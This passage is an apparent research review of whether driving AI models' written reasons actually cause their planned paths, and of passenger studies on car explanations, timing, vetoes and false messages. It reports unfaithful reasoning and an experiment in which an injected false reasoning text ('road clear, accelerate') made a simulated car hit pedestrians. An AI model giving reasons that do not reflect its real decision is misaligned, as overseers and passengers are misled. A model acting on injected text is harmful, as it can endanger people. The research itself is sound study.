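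Alpamayo 2 Super's reported gains over version 1.5 are modest. According to NVIDIA, path error fell from 0.916 to 0.911 metres, and the score on its benchmark for driving reasons rose from 0.414 to 0.433. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 0.502 on that benchmark. In simulation, the new model's driving score was 1.50 ± 0.13, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for the old one. None of these figures measures whether the path depends on the stated reason. Developers can also use Alpamayo 2 Super as a teacher for smaller models that run in the car. Its reasons, like explanations from Waymo's teacher network, would then not be about the network that is driving.

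### Why a matching reason may not be the cause

A driving model's stated reason can agree with its planned path without having caused it. For example, a sentence about a red light and a path that stops at the line can agree because both respond to the light. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, notes that some produce the text and the path from shared visual features, and that the path does not explicitly depend on the text. One motive for this design is speed, since long written reasoning takes too much time for a moving car.

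Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning. By their strictest definition of faithfulness, the path (*a*) may depend only on the last step of the written reasoning (*z*) and not directly on the observations (*o*), so that p(*a* | *z*, *o*) = p(*a* | *z*). If someone overwrote "keep lane" with "turn right", the path would have to turn right whatever the cameras recorded. Alpamayo does not meet this standard, because its action expert can always use the images. Foutter and colleagues also show that consistency between the scene, the reasons and the path is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model can be consistent at every step and still compute its path by some means other than the written reasoning.

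Agreement therefore can't settle the matter, however high it is. Researchers have to change either the written reason or the scene.

### Changing the words

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber, 2026) compared Alpamayo with ORION, another model that writes reasons, in a driving simulator. It first measured how often each model's path matched its stated intention to speed up, hold speed or slow down. ORION's path matched 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation. Alpamayo 1.5 did so as little as 13% of the time when approaching a stopped car, partly because it slowed down early and kept stating an intention to brake when the car was already crawling.

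The researchers then replaced the written reasons on an empty road, and the ranking reversed. ORION's path depended on the text, but apparently not on its meaning. When they inserted a text that ORION had written while braking on another drive, the predicted path became shorter in 81.9% of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres over three seconds. The same words in random order shortened the path in 81.4% of steps, by 0.43 metres. Repeating the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres, nearly twice as much.

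Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the reasons. A false reason about a pedestrian shortened its predicted path by 0.35 metres over two seconds, one about a stopped car shortened it by 0.39 metres, and one that called for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the false reason about the stopped car stayed in place, the simulated car was 20.1 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. As a control, the researchers removed the model's own text and put it back in, and the predicted paths did not change at all.

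These effects would probably be smaller with real video, which Alpamayo was trained on. The simulator's images are unfamiliar to it, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this makes the images influence it less and the words more. The effects were three to five times smaller in Alpamayo-R1 than in version 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning. They may well be right, but version 1.5 also has a better language model and was trained on more data.

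In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used recordings of real driving instead. They tested both Alpamayo models, ORION and AutoVLA. For each scene, they measured how far changing the reason moved the path, subtracted how far paraphrasing the reason moved it, and divided the result by how far blanking out the cameras moved it.

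For ORION and AutoVLA, deleting the reason or replacing it with dots moved the path 15.65% as far, on average, as blanking out the cameras did. Changing the reason's meaning moved it only 3.26% as far. For Alpamayo 1.5, changes of meaning moved it 14% to 19% as far. Manalu and colleagues describe this as weak coupling, but blanking out the cameras is a drastic change to compare against. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path about 2.1 metres further than a paraphrase did, which is more than the width of most cars and could easily determine whether the car hits something.

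A simpler check was less favourable to Alpamayo. When version 1.5 wrote that the car would go left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. Alpamayo-R1's path matched in 59 of 121 scenes. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, even though its path hardly depends on what the reason means. The check may be somewhat unfair to Alpamayo because NVIDIA's labels include "nudges", in which the car moves aside for an obstacle and then returns, so a path that correctly follows the reason could end on either side. But the researchers also found individual paths that plainly contradicted the text.

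### Changing the scene

Manalu and colleagues also erased the object that the reason had named, along with its shadows and reflections, and ran AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models again. The new reasons no longer mentioned the missing object, which suggests that the reasons do describe what is in front of the car. But the paths did not always match the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's reason changed from moving right around a truck to moving left because of another vehicle, while its path stayed about the same.

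Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards to 66 recorded scenes, including fires, falling cyclists and vehicles driving the wrong way. Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason was an appropriate response to the hazard in 16.9% of cases, and its path was appropriate in 15.4%. Both were appropriate, and for the same reason, in 4.6%. In one scene with an added cyclist, the stated reason was that the car would yield, but the path had the car steer without slowing down.

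They also trained their own model with an additional reward for consistent reasoning. It scored 7.6% on the combined measure, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. With 66 scenes, this is about five successes compared with three, which is weak evidence about which model is better. All the models scored low, which is more informative, though they had never been trained on generated images and might do better with real hazards.

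*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) described changes to a driving situation in words, for example by asking what the car would have done if the light had been red. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of these cause-and-effect questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. A model's score was statistically unrelated to how well it planned a path for the altered situation. Most models either overreacted or planned the same path as before.

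### Responding to reasons and reciting them

CARE-Drive reverses the test by having people supply the reasons and observing whether the decision changes. This is closer to the tracking requirement of meaningful human control, which concerns human reasons. The case comes from a video of a Tesla that stayed behind a cyclist for a long time on a narrow road. Double solid lines prohibited overtaking, but the opposite lane was empty. Staying behind was legal but slow, and cyclists find it uncomfortable to have a car behind them for long. In earlier research, a clear majority of experts recommended overtaking despite the lines.

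Suryana and colleagues gave this case to GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it. The prompt contained a simulated view from the driver's seat and facts such as the speeds, the distance to the cyclist and how long the car had been following (24 seconds). Each model had to choose between overtaking and staying behind, and justify its choice. In one condition, the researchers told the model only that it was making decisions for an automated vehicle. In the other, they also listed 13 kinds of human reasons, such as safety, legality, efficiency, comfort and fairness. Avoiding physical harm always took priority, and the prompt included principles for weighing the rest. It did not include the experts' decisions.

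The researchers ran each version 30 times, because the same prompt can produce different answers. They picked the model and style of prompt that agreed most often with the experts. Then they varied details of the situation, including how close an oncoming car was, whether another vehicle was behind and how long the car had been waiting.

A model that responds to reasons would, for example, overtake less readily as the oncoming car gets closer, rather than mention the cyclist's discomfort in its justification and choose as before. Adding the reasons significantly changed the models' decisions and brought them closer to the experts' recommendation, so the models did more than recite the reasons. But they were more sensitive to some factors than to others. If passengers could give a car reasons in this way, such as being late or wanting more room for cyclists, they could not count on every reason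 affecting its decisions.

The result is also weaker than it may seem. A list of reasons with principles for weighing them is close to an instruction, and language models are trained to follow instructions. Since the researchers chose the set-up for its agreement with the experts, the level of agreement probably overstates how well the model matches expert judgment. The experiment does not show whether the model's written justification caused its choice. It also tested a choice between two options, which is much simpler than driving.

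### What imperfect reasons are good for

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* argues that written reasons are useful training labels even when they are imperfect, because they improve the driving, especially in rare situations with few examples to imitate. On difficult scenes, a model trained to write reasons had a path error of 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 for one trained only on paths, an improvement of more than 12%. On ordinary scenes, the improvement was about 5%. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the model that wrote reasons left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for the other model. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which is well within the margin of error.

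Reasoning in words seems to improve driving, at least in NVIDIA's tests, but this is a benefit of functional reasoning. Learning to write reasons might teach the network to detect the right things in the images, which would improve the driving even if the action expert made little use of the written reasons. Foutter and colleagues found signs of this when they compared 200 outputs from Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even where the reasons had stayed the same or become worse.

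NVIDIA also argues that written reasons are useful for audits. They can help engineers find out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of path, and they can feed into safety checks. The experiments with erased objects support the part about perception. If a reason leaves out a cyclist, engineers can easily see that the model may not have registered the cyclist, though the omission doesn't prove it. In the simulator, Nguyen and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned a pedestrian standing or walking in its lane 76% to 86% of the time, and that 17% to 19% of its reasons in those scenes included something that wasn't there.

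Software could also compare the model's stated reason with the car's path during the drive, which is the subject of *Drive the Thoughts* (2026). A mismatch would be a useful warning, but a match would prove little, for the reasons above.

Making the reasons more faithful also creates a risk. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles in the simulated road and replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reason with the false claim that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. Without this claim, the car always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, though it still stopped for a car that blocked the lane. The more a path depends on the written reason, the more damage a wrong reason can do, so a car with faithful reasons would need something like the backup layers in Waymo's cars and Motional's test car.

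The same dependence can also help. On one empty suburban route, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials because its reasons mentioned speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When the researchers inserted the text about accelerating, the car completed the route every time. They could do this because they had access to the model's internal text, which a passenger reading about a nonexistent animal on the screen would not have.

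## Experiments on what the car says, when it speaks and whether it asks first

Researchers have tested whether a driving model acts on its stated reasons by changing those reasons and measuring the car's path. Others have studied how a car's messages affect the people inside, including how they drive, how much they trust the car and what they think of being asked for permission. In the simulator experiments, the researchers scripted both the messages and the driving, so faithfulness was not a problem and it is easier to see how a true explanation affects a person.

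### What the car is doing, why, or both

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, put 64 licensed student drivers into a simulator built from half a Ford Mustang. The students drove a 12-kilometre course themselves, but the car braked automatically when, for example, debris or a jaywalker appeared. There were four groups. One heard no message about the braking, and the others heard one of these:

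- "Car is braking"
- "Obstacle ahead"
- "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"

Koo and colleagues call "Car is braking" a "how" message, although it describes *what* the car is doing, and they call "Obstacle ahead" a "why" message.

After the drive, the students rated how anxious, annoyed and frustrated they had felt, and how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable the car was. The simulator recorded collisions, speeding, traffic light violations, missed stop signs, driving time and the number of times the car went over the edge of the road.

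Only the last of these differed significantly. Students who heard just "Car is braking" went over the edge 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. Students thought better of the car if its message included a reason. They felt best when they heard only the reason and worst when they heard both, but this result deserves less weight because the printed averages for these feelings don't fit the paper's description of the scale.

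The reason did not improve driving by itself. Students who heard only "Obstacle ahead" drove no better than those who heard nothing. "Car is braking" on its own made people steer worse, and Koo and colleagues suggest two explanations. The message may have made drivers feel that the car was responsible, so that they neglected even the steering, which was still their job. It may also have left them wondering why the car was braking. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

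Chance may also partly explain the result. The published test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011. With six independent driving measures, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

If the message did make drivers passive, that is a concern for cars that need a supervising driver. A robotaxi passenger doesn't steer, so only the ratings are relevant to them, and those were better for a short reason.

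### Telling people first, telling them afterwards, or asking

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, studied a car that did all the driving. Their 32 participants sat in a Nissan Versa surrounded by screens and took four drives of six to eight minutes, each with three unexpected events. In one drive, the car explained nothing. In another, a voice explained each action seven seconds beforehand, and in a third, it did so within a second afterwards. In the fourth, the voice gave an explanation and, seven seconds later, asked for permission, for example to slow down for a vehicle with flashing hazard lights. Participants answered aloud, and the car did not take the action if they refused.

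Participants gave the car the highest trust ratings when it explained itself beforehand. Averaged over both timings, explanations had no significant effect on trust compared with silence. Newman's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* reports that Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, compares the car to someone late for an appointment, for whom calling ahead preserves trust better than giving an excuse afterwards. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the drives.

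Participants could change what the car did only in the drive where it asked permission. Under the four-part test for control, a true explanation seven seconds ahead gives a person timely and correct information, and asking permission adds a command that the car obeys. Participants rated the car lower on trust when it asked permission than when it simply explained and acted (p = 0.04), although Du and colleagues had expected asking to produce the most trust. They also liked the car less and thought it less intelligent. When they ranked the four drives by trust, though, they placed asking permission about level with explaining beforehand.

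So adding a veto to an explanation didn't measurably increase trust, and may have reduced it. This doesn't show that people have no use for a veto, because the questionnaire covered only trust, through qualities such as competence and reliability. Du and colleagues suggest that a car that has to ask permission may seem less capable, so giving people more control could make them trust the car less.

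The results may also reflect the choice of events, which differed between the drives. Only the permission drive included an event in which the car said the lane lines were unclear and asked whether to take another route. A car that has trouble with lane lines seems less intelligent whether or not it asks permission.

Most of the questions also had an obvious answer. When a police car approached with its siren on, the car asked whether to pull over and stop. A veto over that is worth very little, and a real car could hardly act on a refusal. A question that depends on the passenger's wishes, such as whether to take a slower but smoother route, would make more sense. The researchers had also told participants that the car drove as well as an average person in all situations, which gave them little reason to refuse anything. Du and colleagues do not report how often anyone refused, so the experiment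 measures attitudes to a veto, not its use.

They did not measure perceived control either, but they cite an earlier simulator experiment by Koo and other colleagues in which drivers felt more in control when the car alerted them before it acted. Those drivers had pedals, which robotaxi passengers do not have.

### How far a car travels during a sentence

At a steady 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 metres per second, or about 42 metres during a three-second sentence. If the car instead starts to brake as the sentence begins, it stops after *v*/*a* seconds and *v*²/2*a* metres, where *v* is its initial speed and *a* is its deceleration. The table assumes that a passenger with an override button listens to the whole sentence and then needs 1.5 seconds to decide and press.

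| Braking | Time to stop | Distance to stop | Speed when the sentence ends | Speed when the passenger presses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gentle (2 m/s²) | 6.9 s | 48 m | 28 km/h | 18 km/h |
| Firm (4 m/s²) | 3.5 s | 24 m | 7 km/h | 0 |
| Emergency (7 m/s²) | 2.0 s | 14 m | 0 | 0 |

When the car brakes firmly or in an emergency, it stops before the passenger can act on the explanation. When it brakes gently, the passenger could cancel only about the last six metres of braking. Even an accurate explanation therefore comes too late to help the passenger usefully override the braking if it starts when the braking does.

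Even a short message comes too late for emergency braking. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, "Obstacle ahead" takes 0.8 seconds, and the response takes another 1.5, for a total of 2.3 seconds. Koo and colleagues' seven-word combined message takes almost three seconds to say. Newer systems can be much wordier. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes software that gives an explanation when it departs from a passenger's request. In one example, the passenger has asked for fast driving and the car slows down for a traffic light. The 28-word explanation would take about 11 seconds to say, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about 155 metres.

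Explaining beforehand works only if the car plans its action early enough. At 50 km/h, a car travels 97 metres in the seven seconds in Du and colleagues' experiment, and the question and answer in the permission drive would raise this to about 150 metres. That much notice is feasible for a traffic jam on the route or a truck blocking the road in the distance, but not for a child who runs out between parked cars.

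When there is time for an explanation, a passenger could therefore use it to control decisions such as the route, the drop-off point or whether to keep waiting behind a parked van. An explanation given after a sudden stop can only help with later decisions.

### Buttons, voices and text

A car can also let passengers act without being asked, by providing buttons that work at any time. Avgousti's 2025 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, tested two such buttons with 36 people in a virtual-reality simulator. "Inform" made a moving car slow down for seven seconds, or made a stationary car creep forward. "Intervene" stopped a moving car or made a stopping car continue, even towards an obstacle that blocked the road. "Intervene" gave people a genuine override, but a car on a real road could not safely obey it.

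All participants took the same three drives in the same order. The first had neither buttons nor explanations, the second had buttons, and the third had both. On the third drive, half the participants heard explanations such as "The car is stopping. Obstacle ahead", and the other half read them.

Trust was 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale with spoken explanations than with written ones, and people who heard the explanations pressed the buttons about one more time on average than people who read them. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.469 for trust and p = 0.519 for button presses). These results do not show that speech and text are equally good, because the 95% confidence interval for trust runs from 0.42 points in favour of text to 0.88 in favour of speech. Avgousti notes that the experiment would ideally have had 64 participants.

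In the thesis's one significant result about the buttons, the 17 participants who commented favourably on them had an average trust score of 5.03, compared with 4.35 for the other 19 (p = 0.047). Avgousti treats this as evidence that buttons increase trust, but she measured trust only after the third drive, when everybody had buttons, so there was no group without them to compare. People who already trusted the car may have been more positive about everything in it, and participants who had said beforehand that they were comfortable with automation did trust it more. A p-value of 0.047 is also weak evidence when it is the only one of six main comparisons below 0.05.

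Most participants (32 of 36) found the third drive the least uncomfortable, but by then they had spent ten minutes getting used to the simulator. In the second drive, Avgousti had told them to press the buttons as much as they could, and pressing them too much could cause a minor collision. This may partly explain why 12 people preferred the drive with no buttons to the one with only buttons.

The comments are more informative about perceived control. One participant wrote that being able to intervene "gave me peace of mind, even though I hardly used it". Another was sometimes unsure whether pressing a button would change anything. Both had the same working buttons, so they had the same actual control.

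Avgousti counted a button press as unnecessary if it changed the car's plan without preventing a collision. Some participants disagreed and thought a press was justified if it avoided hard braking at the last second. Their objection is reasonable, since comfort is a good reason for a passenger to want the car to slow down earlier.

### When silence is better

A car that explains every event soon becomes annoying. In *When 2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) put 41 people aged 19 to 30 in the front passenger seat of a virtual-reality car. Participants watched the road, did a counting task with regular breaks on a phone, or watched a video on the phone. In one set of rides, the car spoke immediately at every event. In the other, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or said nothing, depending on the event and the passenger's activity. The researchers had fixed these choices in advance, so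 the software did not have to work out what a passenger was doing.

The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. In each pair, the first number is for the car that always spoke and the second is for the one that spoke selectively.

| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective policy | Interruption | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency vehicle | Counting task | Speak at once | 1.90 / 2.46 | 5.88 / 5.93 |
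| Later arrival time | Counting task | Wait 20 seconds | 4.02 / 2.56 | 3.98 / 4.22 |
| Blocked drop-off | Video | Wait 20 seconds | 4.34 / 2.51 | 5.10 / 4.78 |
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Say nothing | 3.68 / 1.49 | 4.71 / 2.39 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Say nothing | 3.90 / 1.63 | 3.85 / 2.51 |
| Mild slowdown | Video | Say nothing | 4.39 / 2.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 |

Overall, the selective policy reduced the interruption rating from 3.71 to 2.14, as expected when a car says less. More notably, delaying messages made them less disruptive without a significant loss of usefulness. Silence, by contrast, made the car's communication less useful, especially when a pedestrian crossed the road in plain view.

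Both cars played the same message about the emergency vehicle at the same moment, but participants found it slightly more disruptive from the selective car, a statistically significant difference. This may be because a voice stands out more in a quiet ride. Ratings can therefore shift this much for reasons other than the message or its timing.

Average trust was nearly identical, at 4.95 when the car always spoke and 4.96 when it was selective. But participants who had trusted self-driving cars before the experiment tended to trust the selective car more than the one that always spoke, while distrustful participants tended to do the opposite (the correlation was 0.72). One participant explained that hearing about the emergency vehicle "confirms that the car noticed the event too". For such a person, a message about a visible pedestrian is evidence that the car has detected the pedestrian,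 and they don't get that evidence when the car stays silent.

Designers have a reason to be careful about keeping the car silent, since the passengers who most want to check on it lose the most when it says nothing. Hamid and colleagues propose that the car briefly acknowledge important events and give the details later or not at all. Some participants also asked for a setting to make the car quieter.

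The delayed message about the blocked drop-off would be a problem in a car that let its passenger choose where to stop. In 20 seconds, a car driving at 30 km/h covers about 170 metres, and by then it may have chosen another place to stop. Participants found the delayed message more appropriate than an immediate one, but they had no say in where the car stopped. People who did have a say might well prefer an immediate message, even if it interrupted their video.

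The case for silence about visible events also depends on the passenger being able to see them. *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, an interview-based study of blind and low-vision passengers, treats timely explanations and consistent behaviour as central to keeping their confidence.

One participant in *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) wanted to be kept aware of what a driverless car was doing because, as a passenger, you are "throwing all your trust in it".

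### Explanations by purpose

A car that stops at a crossing could explain why by stating its purpose ("to let the pedestrians cross"), a mechanism ("because pedestrians were on the crossing") or a counterfactual ("without the pedestrians, the car would have kept going"). In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) investigated which kind of explanation people prefer.

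First, 54 people watched short animations of traffic seen from above and explained what a blue car did. The researchers asked them for each type of explanation in turn, and for a plain description. Then 382 other people rated the 986 explanations for detail, completeness and how satisfying they were.

Raters scored explanations that answered the question about purpose slightly higher than counterfactual ones, but they also scored mechanistic explanations higher by about the same margin. The clearer result was that explanations got better ratings the more they seemed to raters to be about the car's goals or intentions, whichever question the writer had answered. This predicted quality better than any other feature the researchers measured. It made no difference whether the writers believed that the blue car was self-driving or had a human driver. People also mentioned purposes unprompted in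 38% of the plain descriptions.

The type of explanation had only a weak effect on whether raters thought it helped them judge when to trust the car. Earlier experiments discussed by Gyevnar and colleagues had found counterfactuals more satisfying and more helpful for predicting what a system would do. They used much simpler systems, such as one that judged whether somebody had drunk too much to drive. The new study did not test prediction, so counterfactuals may still be better for building a mental model of a car, even if people enjoy them less.

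The ratings also could not show whether an explanation was faithful to the car's actual reasons, because the blue car was an animation and had no planner. This matters because a purpose is easy to supply after the fact. The 28-word message about the traffic light ends with "Your safety is my top priority!", which would fit almost any braking, including braking by mistake.

### What passengers ask

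A car could answer passengers' questions instead of choosing an explanation for them. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) showed 17 people six 30-second videos filmed through a windscreen. Two were uneventful, two showed near-crashes and two showed crashes. The researchers presented the videos as recordings from a self-driving car, although people had been driving. After each video, participants could type questions to the "car", and a hidden researcher answered from notes about the scene.

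They asked more than 300 questions, which the researchers sorted into five groups:

| What participants wanted | Share of questions | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To repair their trust after an incident | 23.9% | "Was anyone hurt?" |
| To learn what the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | "How often can you detect road signs?" |
| To check their own theory of what happened | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
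| To contest a decision | 18.5% | "What made you think it was safe to go over the speed limit?" |
| To know the car's situation and condition | 15.5% | "Are your sensors working?" |

A fixed message such as "Obstacle ahead" answers few of these questions. Participants also asked three or four follow-up questions for each main question. They asked little or nothing about uneventful drives.

In a second experiment, Molaei and colleagues tested whether answering people's questions improves their understanding. They divided 83 people into four groups. One group received no explanation, one read a written account of each incident, one could question a language model, and one could do both. The median score on a quiz about the incidents was 56.7 for the group with no explanation and 58.3 for the group that could only ask questions, which was not a significant difference. Both groups that read the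 account had a median of 65.1.

Being able to ask questions was not enough because people did not know what to ask. Just 42% of the questions from the group that had only the language model were about the incident. The written account also had an advantage because it contained many of the facts in the quiz. The result therefore shows that people remember some of what they read, but it is weaker evidence of whether they could predict the car's next move.

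The language model, a version of GPT-3, correctly answered 95% of the questions about the incidents but only about 50% to 60% of the more general questions. Current models would probably do much better on general knowledge, but they would still need access to the planner to explain a particular decision. The model in the experiment had only notes about human drivers, and it once explained a near-crash by saying that its attention had been on communication, presumably because the human driver had been using a phone.

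Some of the questions participants asked in the first experiment were really commands. They asked "Can you slow down?" or whether the car would pull over if it was safe. The researchers had told them beforehand that they had no control over the car, and the video had ended by the time they could type.

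## Experiments with wrong explanations and visible faults

The simulated cars in those experiments mostly gave true messages, but a real car will sometimes give false ones. Two research groups have studied false messages by keeping the driving good and changing only the car's messages about it.

### The same driving with three explanations

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each video lasted 10 to 30 seconds, and the car explained its actions aloud and on a dashboard display. Participants saw nine scenarios three times each, with a different explanation each time. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the explanations were:

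- "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" (all correct)
- "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road" (wrong reason)
- "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road" (wrong action and wrong reason)

After each video, participants gave three ratings from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rather rely on the car in that situation or take control themselves. The researchers dropped three of the 27 scenarios from the analysis because the car drove imperfectly in them, for example by speeding.

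| Measure | All correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Chose to rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All the differences between columns are statistically significant. The last row surprised Kaufman and colleagues, because confidence in the driving fell by more than two points although the car drove identically in all three versions. The drop makes sense from a participant's position. A car that announces a merge while it brakes seems to be malfunctioning, and most people would probably assume that the software that produces the message also does the driving.

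Kaufman and colleagues suggest that designers who can improve only one thing should get the description of the action right. Their results don't clearly support this, since a wrong reason alone worsened every measure more than adding a wrong action then did. The added effect may have been smaller because participants who already disliked the explanation had less room to lower their ratings. A version with a wrong action and a correct reason would have helped to settle which error matters more, but the experiment didn't include one.

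The experiment also had no version without explanations, so it can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. Seeing the same scene three times probably made the errors more obvious than they would be on a real trip. Participants' general trust in self-driving cars was about the same after the experiment as before, though they felt they understood the cars' decisions less well.

The errors were also visible to participants. Passengers would probably rate a false message they couldn't check, such as "Slowing for traffic" after the phantom collision, about as highly as a true one. Good ratings therefore show that an explanation fits what passengers can see, which is a weaker property than faithfulness.

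### Possible harm and difficulty

Kaufman and colleagues examined possible harm in two ways. They first looked at explanations that announced the wrong action and asked what would have happened if the car had taken that action. Announcing a left turn is more alarming if turning left would cause a crash than if it would only lead down the wrong street. When the announced action would have caused a crash, confidence in the driving was a further 0.45 points lower and satisfaction 0.46 lower. Comfort was 0.38 points lower, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The choice between relying on the car and taking control did not change significantly, perhaps because so few people were still willing to rely on it.

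The researchers also had participants rate how harmful and how difficult each driving situation was. For each extra point of harm, comfort was 0.43 points lower and the share of people who chose to rely on the car was about 7 percentage points lower. But that share was 6 percentage points higher for each extra point of difficulty. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people doubt their own driving in very difficult situations.

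Harm and difficulty also changed how much a wrong reason reduced comfort. The average reduction was about 1.1 points, but it was 0.43 points smaller for each extra point of harm and 0.26 points larger for each extra point of difficulty. When the action was wrong too, neither harm nor difficulty significantly affected comfort, possibly because the error was so glaring that the situation no longer mattered.

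It is surprising that wrong explanations mattered less when more was at stake. People may have been so uncomfortable in the dangerous scenes that a wrong explanation could not add much discomfort. The result could also be a statistical artefact. Harm and difficulty were strongly correlated (0.69) across only 24 scenarios, and the estimated effects of two such similar measures can easily have opposite signs. The result does not show that wrong explanations are harmless in dangerous situations.

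### Errors that vague explanations hide

At Oxford, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, studied how detailed a car's explanations should be when its perception makes mistakes. Their 39 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and took three rides of about four minutes each. A steering wheel and pedals were in front of them, but the researchers told them that they could not take over. The order of the rides varied, and the spoken messages differed:

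- On the *vague* ride, the car called traffic lights "traffic signs", pedestrians "road users" and everything else that moved "vehicles".
- On the *specific ride with few errors*, it named the colour of the light and the type of road user. One of its 22 messages was wrong, because it called a car a van.
- On the *specific ride with many errors*, 12 of 24 messages were wrong. The car took a pedestrian for a cyclist, for example, or described a green light as switched off.

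The researchers wrote the errors into the messages and kept the driving unaffected. The car obeyed the traffic rules and avoided collisions on every ride. Participants rated each ride from 1 to 7 and pressed a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe during it.

| Average | Vague | Specific, few errors | Specific, many errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
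| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues expected people to feel safest with vague explanations, but participants felt just as safe with specific ones that contained few errors. In the abstract of their 2024 preprint, *A Transparency Paradox?*, they reported that vague explanations made people feel less safe. Their statistical tests did not support that claim either, and they dropped it from the journal version.

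The ride with many errors made people significantly more anxious than either of the other rides. They also felt less safe on it than on the ride with few errors (p = 0.017). Perceived safety did not differ significantly between the ride with many errors and the vague ride, although the averages were a full point apart.

Passengers' wish to take over is harder to interpret. It differed significantly between the vague ride and the one with many errors (p = 0.017), but not between the two specific rides (p = 0.61). Omeiza and colleagues conclude that errors had no significant influence on the wish to take over, and suggest that passengers may tolerate errors better than expected. But with 39 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The average rose by about half a point from the vague ride to the specific ride with fewer errors, and by about half a point again to the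 one with many. Seven people wrote about wanting to take over after the ride with many errors, and two did after each of the others.

*Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report apparently on the same 39 people, covers only the vague ride and the specific ride with few errors. It concludes that specific explanations increased passengers' wish to take over. If so, specific explanations may have this effect even when they are nearly all correct, perhaps because people are more likely to check a precise message.

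One participant on the ride with many errors wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road, "to be sure the vehicle is taking the right decision". The explanations had led this passenger to monitor the car somewhat like a safety driver, but the passenger could not take the wheel.

### Reassurance or disclosure

Another participant preferred the general words because "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings". But calling both vans and cars "vehicles" only makes the messages less likely to be wrong, without improving the car's perception. Designers therefore face a dilemma, because a vague explanation may comfort people by hiding a fault, and a specific one may alarm them when they can do nothing about it.

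The dilemma is serious only if the car's perception makes many errors. When errors were few, vague explanations did not make people feel any safer or calmer, and six people found them unintelligible. Vague explanations would also hide fewer errors in a real car than in the experiment, where the researchers edited the messages so that no error showed. Using the same vocabulary, a real car that mistook a pedestrian for a cyclist would announce a "vehicle" while its passenger saw a person walking across the road.

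One answer is to give passengers accurate detail. Omeiza and colleagues want regulators to consider standards for the accuracy of perception and to require clear displays of what the car has detected. They also appeal to honesty and informed consent. Kaufman and colleagues think companies should be confident that explanations are accurate before deploying them, or perhaps not deploy them at all. Detail can be useful even to a passenger without controls, who may decide not to ride in a car that keeps confusing pedestrians with cyclists. It also doesn't have to alarm passengers. The 2024 review *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* describes research by Goldman and Bustin in which explanations of a risk and of the car's next step made people less willing to take manual control.

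But "accurate" can mean correct about the road or faithful to the car's decision. If the perception software mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist and the car brakes, "a cyclist is crossing the road" is false about the road but faithful to the decision, like the nonexistent stopped vehicle on CW-Net's screen. A company could make the message match the road by taking it from a better model that doesn't drive the car. Passengers would probably like the car more, but they would no longer learn what the driving software had detected. To make the explanation accurate in both senses, the company has to fix the perception software.

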